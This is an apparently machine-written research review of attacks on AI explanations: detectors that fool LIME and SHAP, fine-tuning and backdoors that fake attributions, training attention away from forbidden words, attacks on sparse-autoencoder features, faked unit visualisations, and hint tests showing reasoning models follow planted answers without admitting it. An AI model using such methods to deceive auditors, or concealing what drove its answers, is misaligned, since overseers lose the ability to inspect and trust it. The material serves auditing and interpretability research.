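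$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\big(f(x_z) - w \cdot z\big)^2.$$

For text, $z$ is a list of ones and zeros that records which words the copy $x_z$ keeps, and $\pi(z)$ gives more weight to copies close to the original. The fitted weights $w$ are the attribution scores. Kernel SHAP, the version of SHAP that works with any model, solves a similar problem, but it derives $\pi$ from game theory and replaces features with values from a background dataset.

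Most of these copies look unlike anything a real user would submit. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, turned that into an attack. They made altered copies of real records in the way the explainer does, and trained a detector to tell the copies from the originals. The deployed system then behaves as

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks real,}\\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

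where $f$ is a biased model and $\psi$ a harmless one. Real people get the biased decision, while the explainer mostly measures the harmless model.

The tests used three datasets covering 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. The biased model used only race, or sex in the loan data, and the harmless model used only one irrelevant feature. LIME ranked the irrelevant feature as the most important for every held-out defendant and community and for 91% of loan applicants. The system's decisions on real records always matched the biased model's.

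The attack was less effective against SHAP. The sensitive feature no longer ranked first in the explanations for all the communities, 84% of defendants and 85% of loan applicants, but the system agreed with the biased model on only 75%, 91% and 80% of real records respectively. On the communities data, the system decided a quarter of real records differently from the biased model because the detector mistook them for queries.

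The attack also needs an accurate detector. On the defendants' data, the attack on LIME worked reliably once the detector's F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, passed 0.8. SHAP's explanations began to shift at about 0.45 but changed only gradually. A system built to fool LIME did not work against SHAP.

Mia and Pritom (2025), in *Explainable but Vulnerable*, got around that last limitation by combining detectors for both explainers. They repeated the attack on tabular datasets for detecting phishing, malware, network intrusions and fraudulent shops. The attack hid the protected feature on every dataset and with all four types of model they tried.

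### Hiding the cause in the probabilities

Slack and colleagues' system consists of two models and a detector, so verifying that every answer came from one registered network would rule it out. That check would not stop Makrut, an attack on LIME from *Model-Manipulation Attacks Against Black-Box Explanations* (Hegde, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024), because Makrut works inside a single classifier. It exploits the difference between the hard label, which is the class the model picks, and the soft labels, which are the probabilities behind the choice. A decision depends only on the hard label, but LIME fits its linear model to the soft labels.

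Suppose the lender's original model refuses an applicant with probability 0.95, and the probability falls to 0.10 when LIME removes the postcode. Fine-tuning could change these probabilities to 0.51 and 0.49. The model would still refuse the applicant with the postcode and accept them without it, but LIME would now measure a change of only 0.02. If removing the income figure moves the probability from 0.51 to 0.60, the model still refuses the applicant, but income gets a larger score than the postcode.

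Hegde and colleagues fine-tuned models to minimise a weighted sum of two errors, one for wrong labels and one for the distance between LIME's explanation and the explanation the attacker wants. They used this method to make a model's explanations uninformative, to make an unfair model look fair (fairwashing), and to produce a chosen explanation whenever a trigger appears in the input.

In a separate test, Mia and Pritom applied Makrut to a small neural network that detects intrusions. They wanted to hide the failed logins feature, and its average LIME score fell from 0.35 to 0.14, moving it from first place to third. But the model's F1 score also dropped from 82 to 77, so some of its hard labels changed. On their other datasets, the F1 score stayed about the same.

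Makrut can greatly change a model's probabilities (soft labels) without changing its decisions (hard labels) only if the software always takes the most probable token. The attack is more limited when a chatbot samples its answers. Lowering the probability of refusal from 0.95 to 0.51 would then make the chatbot approve nearly half of the applicants it would almost always have turned down.

### Broken text and fluent queries

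Deleting words from a sentence produces text that is easy to recognise, such as "movie bad" from "The movie was bad". A language model already computes the probability of each next token, which is much of what a detector of such queries needs. However, Slack and colleagues tested only tabular data, and ordinary users also send chatbots fragments, misspellings and strings of search terms. A detector that relied on broken grammar alone would misclassify many of these users as auditors and give them the harmless model's answers. A company that serves the model has a better signal, because an explainer sends a long run of nearly identical prompts.

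One response is to make the queries look real. *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling* (2020) does this for tables by changing how LIME draws its altered records. For text, *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model to rewrite the sentence. A program chooses which words to keep, and the second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the main experiments, replaces the rest with fluent alternatives. Of the 20 rewrites per text, half should preserve the classifier's label and half should flip it, so "The movie was bad" might become "The movie was dull" or "The movie was great". The program then fits a linear model, much as LIME does.

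Mihaila and colleagues explained the decisions of BERT classifiers on 150 short texts and compared the attribution scores with the words that human annotators had marked as important. Their main measure is the probability that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one, where guessing gives 0.5. For LIME-LLM, it was 0.68 on film reviews, 0.63 on toxic posts and 0.60 on ungrammatical sentences, compared with 0.51, 0.34 and 0.26 for ordinary LIME.

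This is a test of plausibility, because an explainer scores well by agreeing with people, whatever the classifier was doing. The design may also favour such agreement, since the program is more likely to mask words already assumed to matter, such as strong sentiment words. Mihaila and colleagues did not test the method against an adversary or on a generative model. Fluent rewrites remove the easiest clue, but a developer could produce thousands of them in the same way and train a detector to recognise the rewriting model's style. Nobody seems to have tried this, so it is unclear how much protection the method gives.

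### Backdoors that bring their own explanation

The attacks so far distort explanations across the board. With a backdoor, the distortion appears only when the input contains the trigger. Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022), in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, start from a trained classifier and fine-tune it on ordinary inputs mixed with copies that contain the trigger. The training minimises

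$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda\, D\big(g(f,x),\, r_x\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}$ penalises wrong labels, $r_x$ is the explanation the attacker wants for $x$, and $D$ measures the distance to it. For ordinary inputs, the targets are the true label and the original model's explanation.

Fooling, red herring and full disguise attacks differ only in the target label and explanation for triggered inputs. Fooling uses the correct label and a fixed pattern, such as a square, as the explanation. A red herring uses the attacker's label and an explanation that highlights something harmless. Full disguise also uses the attacker's label, but with the original model's explanation of that input.

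Noppel and colleagues tested all three on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, with a classifier that was 91.9% accurate. The trigger was a small square covering 1.6% of the image. Under full disguise, the classifier labeled at least 99.8% of triggered images from other classes "automobile", and its accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 90.9% or higher.

A heat map tends to highlight the trigger of an ordinary backdoor, because the trigger is the reason for the label. The SentiNet defence relies on this. It cuts out the highlighted region, pastes it onto other images and checks whether their labels change too. Using SentiNet's measurements, Noppel and colleagues could tell triggered images from clean ones with at least 97% accuracy when the backdoor was ordinary, but with at most 66.4% accuracy when it used full disguise. Guessing gives 50%.

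Full disguise makes little sense against a malware detector, since an analyst would notice a "harmless" verdict next to a list of malicious features. Noppel and colleagues therefore used a red herring against an Android malware detector. Their trigger was a set of ten rare web addresses, which a criminal can add to an app without affecting how it runs. Every malicious app with the trigger passed as harmless, and the explanation's top ten features were almost always the harmless ones the attackers had picked.

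Ordinary testing misses such a backdoor because it uses inputs without the trigger, and the training preserves both the labels and the explanations on those inputs. A tester is also unlikely to find the trigger by chance. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token phrases, so a tester who tried a million at random would have about one chance in 125 million of hitting the right one. The odds improve if the model also reacts to similar phrases. Fine-tuning can also change the model's performance on inputs without the trigger. The malware detector's precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, fell from 66% to 57% on such apps, which a tester with the original model for comparison would notice.

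These backdoors also usually fooled only the explanation method they were trained to fool, so an auditor who picks a method the attacker did not expect may still see the trigger. The attacker also needs control of the training. Noppel reports an attempt to plant such a backdoor by poisoning only the training data. It required altering every batch and failed if the victim used a different model of graphics card.

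The evidence comes from small classifiers of images and app features. With a generative model, every training step would require second derivatives through a far larger network.

### Downloads, adapters and interfaces

Anyone who downloads a model can run any explainer on it, including integrated gradients, without the developer seeing the queries. A plain file of weights can't include a separate detector, so the deception has to be in the weights, as it is with a facade, Makrut or a backdoor. Fine-tuning the downloaded model might remove the manipulation. But as Wang and colleagues point out, fine-tuning also changes the underlying model, so a different explanation afterwards would not prove that anyone had tampered with the old one.

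Many people download only an adapter, a small file that modifies a model they already have. The usual kind, LoRA, replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix $W$ and a rank-8 adapter, $B$ and $A$ together hold 65,536 numbers, 0.4% as many as $W$. According to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), public hubs host hundreds of thousands of adapters, and users often merge them after little more than a quick check. Its experiments show that poisoned training data can reliably plant a backdoor in an adapter.

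Whether an adapter could also falsify explanations is an open question. An adapter cannot widen the network, so it cannot add a facade alongside the original layers. Noppel and colleagues found that their backdoors needed larger changes to the weights than ordinary backdoors, and a small adapter may not be able to make changes that large. Users also have the unmodified model and can compare its heat maps with those of the adapted one.

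A provider has an advantage over users who can reach its model only through an interface. These users can't compute gradients, so they depend on explainers like LIME and SHAP, and the provider receives every query along with its timing and the account it came from. The provider can also leave the model unchanged and explain a fair model instead. In a version that Noppel describes, the provider trains several fair models and, for each customer, picks one that agrees with the real decision. Customers could try to expose manipulated explanations by querying the system, but Baniecki and Biecek report that in experiments this required an impractical number of queries.

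A proof that an explanation came from a particular model would prevent that swap, but it would not prevent Makrut, which uses only one model. If a chatbot's interface returns text without probabilities, an explainer has to sample several answers to each altered prompt and compare them. The audit then takes many times more queries, and the provider can study all of them for signs of an auditor.

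## Attention weights and internal features

An auditor who distrusts attribution scores can instead inspect the model's attention weights or features read from its activations. Both are easier to fake than they seem, because the developer controls the computation that produces them. They don't depend on queries that a dishonest developer could recognise, but the developer can falsify attention weights by adding a single term to the training objective.

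### From attention weights to an output

For a single position, the attention formula reduces to $o = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$, where $v_j$ is the value of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is its attention weight. The weights are the softmax of the scaled products of the query and the keys.

Suppose the lender's model reads the three tokens "income", "postcode" and "name", and the scaled products are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the attention weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Let each value be a single number that adds to the refusal score: 0.1 for the income, 2 for the postcode and 0 for the name. The output is then

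$$0.665 \times 0.1 + 0.245 \times 2 + 0.090 \times 0 \approx 0.56.$$

The income gets two thirds of the attention, but the postcode contributes 88% of the output because its value is twenty times as large. The output would also be 0.56 if the weights were 0 for the income, 0.28 for the postcode and 0.72 for the name. A heat map of those weights would highlight the name, even though it contributes nothing to the output.

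### Does attention explain anything?

In 2019, researchers debated whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. The debate was mostly about recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text word by word and carries information forward. These networks had only one or two attention layers. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction.

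Jain and Wallace found that attention weights correlated only weakly with gradient scores. The rank correlation averaged 0.37 on long film reviews and about 0.1 on messages about hockey and baseball. They then kept the rest of the network fixed and searched for the attention weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, they shifted the attention from "waste" to "was", and the output stayed the same. The main exception was hospital notes on patients with diabetes. A few telltale words seem to determine the prediction in those cases, and moving attention off them did change it.

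Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set the highest attention weight in the final attention layer to zero, rescaled the others and checked whether the predicted class changed. For their main model, in 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither this nor deleting a random weight changed the class. They also deleted weights in ranked order until the class changed. In every model whose lower layers mixed information between words, a gradient ranking needed fewer deletions at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did.

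Much of the trouble seems to come from mixing information across positions. In a recurrent network, the vector at the seventh position carries information about the whole text, so a weight on that position reflects more than the seventh word. When Jain and Wallace used a simple network that processed each word separately, the correlation on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. Serrano and Smith likewise found that attention did about as well as gradients, or better, in networks without mixing. Transformers mix information in every layer, so these results are not encouraging for them, although neither experiment included a transformer.

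Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace's alternative attention weights did not come from any model. A trained network computes its attention weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model, but Jain and Wallace chose new weights independently of those parameters and separately for each text. A film review has 179 tokens on average and the classifier reduces them to one number, so many sets of weights unsurprisingly give the same result.

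Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained a whole second model to imitate the first one's predictions with different attention, minimising

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b).$$

The first term measures how far the second model's predictions $\hat y_a$ are from the original's $\hat y_b$, and the second rewards distance between their attention weights. This worked, but had a smaller effect. On a scale from 0 (identical weights) to 0.69 (no overlap), the second model reached 0.41 to 0.51 on four datasets while matching the original's accuracy. Some of the original datasets were also poor tests. On two news datasets, fixing all the weights at the same value barely changed accuracy, so the models hardly needed attention.

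"Attention is not not Explanation" also tests the weights in a simpler network that scores each word without seeing its neighbours. On film reviews, this network reached an F1 score of 0.91 with the original attention weights, 0.86 with equal weights and 0.70 with the adversary's. The adversary's weights did as well as the original's on only one of four datasets. These results are good evidence that trained attention picks out informative words, but weaker evidence about why the original model made a particular prediction, because a word can be informative without that model having relied on it.

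Later evidence is mixed. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) argues that making the second model copy the original's predictions, including its mistakes, pushes it towards similar attention and so limits the search for alternatives. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried the same training on question answering and inference but could not make the attention diverge. This result counts somewhat in favour of attention as an explanation, because answering questions about a document is closer to what chatbots do than sorting film reviews is, though the attack may have failed only because the method was wrong for the task.

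### Training attention away from forbidden words

A lender facing an audit does not need attention weights that are as different as possible. It needs weights that avoid the postcode. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to do this by adding a penalty to the usual training loss:

$$\mathcal{R} = -\lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_{j \in I}\alpha_j\Big),$$

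where $I$ is the set of forbidden words. The penalty is zero if those words get no attention, $0.69\lambda$ if they get half of it, and $4.6\lambda$ if they get 99%. In a transformer, the developer can average the penalty over all attention heads, or apply it only to the head that attends most to the forbidden words. The second version is meant for an auditor who inspects the heads one by one.

Pruthi and colleagues chose tasks in which the forbidden words were useful or indispensable. The table gives their results for BERT, in percentages, when they penalised the head attending most to the forbidden words, with $\lambda = 1$. The attention figures are also for the head attending most to those words.

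| Task | Forbidden words | Accuracy without those words | Accuracy, normal training | Accuracy with penalty | Attention, normal training | Attention with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or physician | Gender words | 95.0 | 97.2 | 97.4 | 99.7 | < 0.001 |
| Gender of a person | Gender words | 72.8 | 100 | 99.8 | 99.7 | < 0.0001 |
| Sentiment of a film review | The review itself, but not an unrelated sentence added to it | 50.4 | 90.8 | 90.2 | 96.2 | < 0.001 |
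| Admission, from reference letters | Percentile and rank | 68.2 | 74.7 | 75.9 | 28.9 | < 0.01 |

The film reviews show most clearly that attention weights can mislead. Without the review a model can only guess, so a model that is right 90% of the time must be using it, even though the attention weights suggest that it reads only the unrelated sentence. The occupation task is less clear evidence, because gender words added only about two points of accuracy. The attack also made smaller models less accurate. A recurrent network's accuracy on film reviews fell from 77% to 61%.

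The penalty makes the model itself carry the information by another route, whereas a facade adds a second network. Pruthi and colleagues identified two such routes. In the first, recurrent networks pass the information to neighbouring words before attention is applied. When the researchers set the attention on gender words to exactly zero after training, a recurrent network still identified a person's gender more than 99% of the time. In the same test, accuracy fell to about 50% for a network with no connections between words, which had used the second route of enlarging the forbidden words' vectors. In the lending example, cutting the postcode's weight from 0.245 to 0.00245 and raising its value from 2 to 200 would leave its contribution at 0.49. Both demonstrations used the simpler networks, so it is less certain how BERT did it.

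They also attacked small recurrent models that generate text. In translation from English to German, attention normally links each German word to the English word it comes from. Training with the penalty reduced the attention on the matching words from 20.6% to 1.1%. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, fell from 24.4 to 20.6, still well above the 14.9 of a model with no attention at all. A milder penalty left 7% of the attention on the matching words and lowered BLEU by less than one point. So attention can mislead in generation too, but in real translation the deception lowered quality.

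To test whether people would be deceived, Pruthi and colleagues showed three graduate students occupation predictions with the attended words highlighted. The students saw 50 examples from each of three recurrent networks, all about 96% accurate, and judged whether gender had influenced each prediction. They said it had for 66% of the ordinary model's predictions and none of the penalised model's. They also rated how well the highlighted words captured the reasons for the predictions, on a scale from 1 to 4. The penalised model scored 2.67, slightly below the ordinary model's 3.00. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary also hid the influence of gender, but it scored only 1.00 because it usually put all its attention on one uninformative word. Training a model to avoid attending to a few words evidently deceives people better than making its attention as different as possible from the ordinary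 model's.

Three students are a very small sample, though they agreed almost perfectly. The study also does not establish how many predictions gender influenced, so the 66% does not measure how well people read unmanipulated attention maps.

### Attention rollout

Raw attention weights from a transformer's upper layers refer to vectors that already mix many tokens. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced, tries to trace them back to the input. Each layer adds its attention output to the vector that was already at that position, so the method gives half the credit to attention and half to the position itself. It then multiplies the layers together:

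$$\hat A^{(l)} = \tfrac12 A^{(l)} + \tfrac12 I, \qquad R = \hat A^{(L)}\,\hat A^{(L-1)}\cdots \hat A^{(1)}.$$

Here $A^{(l)}$ is the matrix of layer $l$'s attention weights, usually averaged over heads, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The product adds up every path from an input token to a final position, as *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) shows with a three-token example.

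In a small transformer that predicted whether a verb should be singular or plural, rollout's scores for the final layer had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the effect of blanking out each word, compared with 0.29 for raw attention. On a DistilBERT sentiment classifier, the correlations with gradients were only 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention.

Abnar and Zuidema did all this on transformers in which every position can see the whole text. They warned that rollout would favour early tokens in a decoder, the kind of transformer behind chatbots, where a position sees only itself and what came before. Three tokens are enough to show how badly. If every position divides its attention equally among the tokens it can see, then in each layer

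$$\hat A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0\\ 1/4 & 3/4 & 0\\ 1/6 & 1/6 & 2/3\end{pmatrix}.$$

After two layers, rollout assigns 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44 of the third position's attribution to the first, second and third tokens. After 32 layers, it assigns more than 99.9% to the first token, even though no position attended to that token more than to any other it could see. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for the number of tokens each position can see.

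Rollout also leaves out the value vectors. It could detect information that travels through neighbouring tokens in lower attention layers, but it would miss a model that lowers a word's attention weight and enlarges its value vector to compensate. Because its formula doesn't include the output, it gives the same map whether an auditor wants to explain the word "approved" or the word "rejected".

### SAGE and vision transformers

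A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them like tokens. Zheng, Li and Liu (2026), in *Manipulating the Mind's Eye*, attack these models by changing the image. Their method, A-SAGE or SAGE for short, changes the label and the explanation together, so it is a dual attack in Noppel's terms. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + 0.4\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}} + 0.6\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{lrp}}.$$

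The first term pushes the model away from the correct label. The second is the average of $\sum_j A_{ij}\log_2 A_{ij}$ over all layers, heads and positions. For an image of 196 patches, this sum is 0 when a position attends to a single patch and −7.6 when it attends to all patches equally, so minimising it spreads attention more evenly across the patches.

The third term targets the heat map. The map comes from AttnLRP, an explainer that passes the output score back through the network, dividing it among the inputs of each layer. SAGE computes this map for the clean image and marks the highest-scoring patches as key. As it alters the image, it lowers the average score of the key patches and raises that of the rest. SAGE takes 12 steps and changes no pixel value by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

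Images made with one transformer, CaiT-S, changed the label in 91% of cases on DeiT-B, 79% on ViT-B and 50% on ResNet-50, a convolutional network. These figures don't measure whether the explanations were misleading. In a test with another source model, the two terms aimed at attention and explanations also raised the average success rate at changing labels on other transformers from 76% to 83%.

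The evidence about explanations is weaker. Zheng and colleagues report that the heat maps before and after the attack have a similarity close to zero. In one example, a cup of espresso is relabeled "eggnog" and the map moves to the white froth. They interpret this as a false justification for the wrong label, but a faithful map for "eggnog" should also differ from one for "espresso", and the froth may be what the model responded to in the altered image. The third term only rearranges the scores for the true label, so the objective does not optimize for convincing evidence of the wrong one. They also did not test whether the maps convinced readers.

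The SAGE paper presents its attack as the first of its kind on vision transformers, but *Breaking the Illusion of Security via Interpretation* (2025) had already described AdViT, which misleads both a transformer and its explainer.

### Large decoders

A decoder with 80 layers and 64 heads per layer produces 5,120 sets of attention weights for every token it generates, or 512,000 for a 100-token answer, so someone has to choose which to show. A lender may well find a head that attends mostly to an applicant's income, and could publish that head's weights without retraining the model. Averaging the heads avoids this choice but can hide a single head that is important to the output.

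Attention is also only one part of each layer. *SkipPLUS* (2024) notes that researchers doubt last-layer attention maps in vision transformers for this reason. The rest of the layer can treat the same incoming information quite differently. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gives an example from a language model told not to say a certain word. In the hardest cases, the forbidden word got 1.1% of the attention when the model said it anyway and 1.2% when the model obeyed, while the words "Do not" got 0.6% either way. An auditor could not have told from those attention maps whether the model had obeyed.

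The largest transformer in Pruthi and colleagues' experiments was BERT-base, so their attack remains untested at the scale of a modern chatbot. Computation is unlikely to be the obstacle, because a model already produces attention weights when it runs and the penalty needs only ordinary gradients, whereas falsifying gradient explanations by fine-tuning takes second derivatives. Deciding what to penalise would be harder, because the postcode's influence can pass through any later token, including words the model has already written in a long answer.

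Changes to an image can also shift attention in vision-language models. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows examples in which attention moves away from the initially dominant regions as an attack on the model's answers proceeds. *VIP* (2025) alters images to reduce the image encoder's attention to chosen regions, so that the encoder passes on less information from them. In such a case the new attention map may be accurate. A changed map is misleading only if the information still reaches the output by another route, which is what Pruthi and colleagues checked.

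### Sparse autoencoders

Attention weights describe where information came from. To find out what the information is, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a short list of active features. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, give its two steps as

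$$z = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The vector $h$ holds the language model's activations at one position, and $z$ has one entry per feature, with up to 131,000 features in these experiments. The function $\phi$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero, for example by keeping only the largest few. The second step rebuilds the activations as $\hat h$ from the remaining features, and training keeps $\hat h$ close to $h$. People or other language models then name each feature based on the texts that activate it.

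The cut-off in $\phi$ makes the list sensitive to small changes in the scores. Suppose three features score 3.00, 1.02 and 1.00, and the autoencoder keeps two. If the third feature's score rises by 0.03, it replaces the second feature, and half the explanation changes.

Li and colleagues tested how much an attacker could do by changing a single token, using Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. All three models generate text, so this evidence is among the most directly relevant on explanation attacks.

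1. The attacker picks a token to replace, or adds one at the end.
2. Gradients give a shortlist of 300 promising replacements.
3. In each round, the attacker tries up to 200 candidates and keeps the one that moves the features furthest in the desired direction.
4. After 10 to 30 rounds, the attacker compares the most active features before and after.

The researchers repeated this for every position in the text and averaged the results. On the larger Gemma model, one token left only 20% to 30% of the original top features in place. When they aimed for the features of an unrelated text instead, the overlap with that text nearly doubled. They could also switch off about 90% of the individual features they selected. The main failures came when they tried to switch on the features with the lowest activation, probably because many of these never activate on any text.

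As a control, Li and colleagues had another language model replace one word with a synonym. This left 66% to 73% of the top features in place and never switched a selected feature on or off. The list of top features is therefore rather unstable even without an attacker, but an attacker can make it much less stable.

It is harder to say whether the new features are false. An autoencoder is a fixed function, so its features cannot change unless the model's activations do. Li and colleagues argue that the activations hardly changed in meaning. They trained simple classifiers to read one broad fact from the activations, such as whether a news headline was about business, and the classifiers missed that fact at most 4.5 percentage points more often after the attack. But the activations can still encode that fact after a strange new token has changed much else in them. The researchers also read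 the models' summaries of the altered texts, and the new token rarely appeared in them. This is useful evidence that the models largely ignored the token, though the researchers did not require the output to stay the same.

Feature names can be unreliable even without an attacker. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, changed one labelled attribute of an image at a time and checked whether the feature matched to that attribute responded as expected. For autoencoders trained on two image models, more features could make the match worse.

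### Faked pictures of what a unit detects

Researchers often study a single unit in an image network by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels step by step to make a picture that activates the unit as strongly as possible. For a unit that detects feathers, the result should be a picture full of feathers. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks in which this method produces a picture of something else.

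Their method resembles Slack and colleagues' attack on LIME, because it recognises the explainer's inputs. Let $F$ be the feather unit and $D$ a unit that detects donuts. A small added classifier $E$ gives 1 for a real photograph and 0 for an artificial picture. With a large constant $k$, their circuit amounts to

$$A = \max(0,\, D - kE) + \max(0,\, F - k(1-E)).$$

For a photograph, the first part is zero and $A$ behaves like the feather unit. During visualisation the second part is zero, so the picture shows donuts. Geirhos and colleagues modified every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1 in this way, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a similar circuit they made the pictures show the Mona Lisa.

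They then did this without a classifier. Artificial pictures activate units far more strongly than photographs do, so they added units to a ResNet-50 that stay at zero until the activation exceeds anything seen in real images. With this change, all 512 units in one layer produced nearly the same picture, and accuracy did not change.

Both tricks require control of the model, but the weakness they exploit also exists in ordinary networks. Geirhos and colleagues found that ordinary networks process these artificial pictures through largely different units from those they use for photographs of the same thing. They also proved that such pictures are reliable only if one already knows a great deal about the network.

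An auditor can get around the manipulation by looking at the real photographs that activate a unit most, because the altered units respond normally to these. People usually name sparse autoencoder features from the real text that activates them most, so the attack does not apply to them directly. It could work against a tool that searches for artificial text to activate a feature as strongly as possible, because such a search tends to produce a string of unrelated tokens, which a small classifier could learn to recognise.

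## Written rationales and chains of thought

An adversary can falsify the reasons that a model writes for its own answers without computing a single gradient.

### More generated text

A rationale is text the model generates, not a readout of its computation. A rationale written after the answer can't have caused it, and a chain of thought written before the answer may not have caused it either. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) calls reasoning post-hoc when the model generates it after the conclusion is already established, which can happen even if the answer comes last in the output.

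The paper tests for this by cutting the reasoning off after each sentence and checking what the model then answers. Suppose the lender's model writes eight sentences about an applicant and then refuses the loan. If it also refuses when cut off after the second sentence or any later one, the last six sentences probably made no difference. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Boppana and colleagues in which models often continued writing long after their answer was fixed.

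Post-hoc reasoning can still be accurate. For example, a model might decide to reject an applicant because their income is low, then give low income as the reason. Reasoning that did determine the answer can also omit something that influenced it. To detect an omission, researchers need to know at least one real influence on the answer, which is easiest if they introduce the influence themselves.

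### The hint test

The test has four steps.

1. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer.
2. They ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. They count the hint as influential if the model switches to that option.
4. For those cases only, a judge, usually another language model, decides whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The result is an admission rate:

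$$\frac{\text{influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all influenced answers}}.$$

A rate of 100% would not prove that the reasoning is faithful, because the test checks only one influence.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach of biasing a model's prompt to test its explanation. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that they, for example, arranged the answers to worked examples in a positional pattern or attributed a suggested answer to an authority. The models' answers shifted, but their explanations didn't mention the bias.

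Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. According to Young, it used six types of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The reasoning tended to be longer when it omitted a hint. When reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

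Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using the same six categories of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Admission rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference. The table gives the rates, as percentages, for the five text hints according to two judges. The sixth hint moved the wrong option to the top of the list and rarely changed an answer.

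| Hint | What the prompt tells the model | Judge asking whether the reasoning depends on the hint | Judge looking for keywords first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Metadata | Tags attached to the question give this option as the answer | 69.9 | 60.4 |
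| Grader | The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Unethical information | The answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4 | 88.4 |

The professor hint has the second-lowest admission rate with one judge and the highest with the other. The second judge counted any matching phrase as an admission, even if the model mentioned the professor and then argued for the option as if on its own merits. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8% in Young's study, nearly twice Anthropic's figure, and Young suggests that more explicit hints are part of the reason. Because both the judge and the wording of the hints matter, admission rates from different studies are hard to compare.

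Young also searched the reasoning traces and final answers separately for keywords, which appeared in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression. However, a trace may contain "professor" because it restates the prompt, and a short answer has little room for such details. The gap still matters to anyone who sees only the answer, and companies often hide their models' full reasoning, partly because competitors could use it to copy the model.

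In October 2026, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, published results for eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They gave each model 60 graduate-level science questions that it had answered correctly in at least half of four attempts, so that it would have less reason to take a hint out of ignorance. The simple version of the hint was an answer tag in the metadata. Because a model sometimes picks the hinted option by chance, they measured

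$$\Delta = P(\text{follows the hint without admitting it}) - P(\text{picks that option with no hint}).$$

All eleven models had a positive $\Delta$, from 0.03 for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120B to 0.38 for GPT-5.5, which means that GPT-5.5 gave the planted answer without acknowledging it on at least 38% of the questions. The models that followed hints most often were not the ones that concealed them most. Gemini 3 Flash followed them most often but was only average at concealment. Part of the concealment in closed models may come from summarization, because providers often release a summary of the reasoning instead of the full text, and a summary can omit an acknowledgment.

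### Without a planted hint

Rationales can also mislead when nobody has tampered with the prompt. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models pairs of reversed questions, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A. The correct answer to exactly one question in each pair is "yes", so a model that argues plausibly for "no" both times can't be applying one consistent rule.

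For example, when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always answered "no", with the rationale that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it still answered "no" in 126 of 200 runs. Its rationale was then that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

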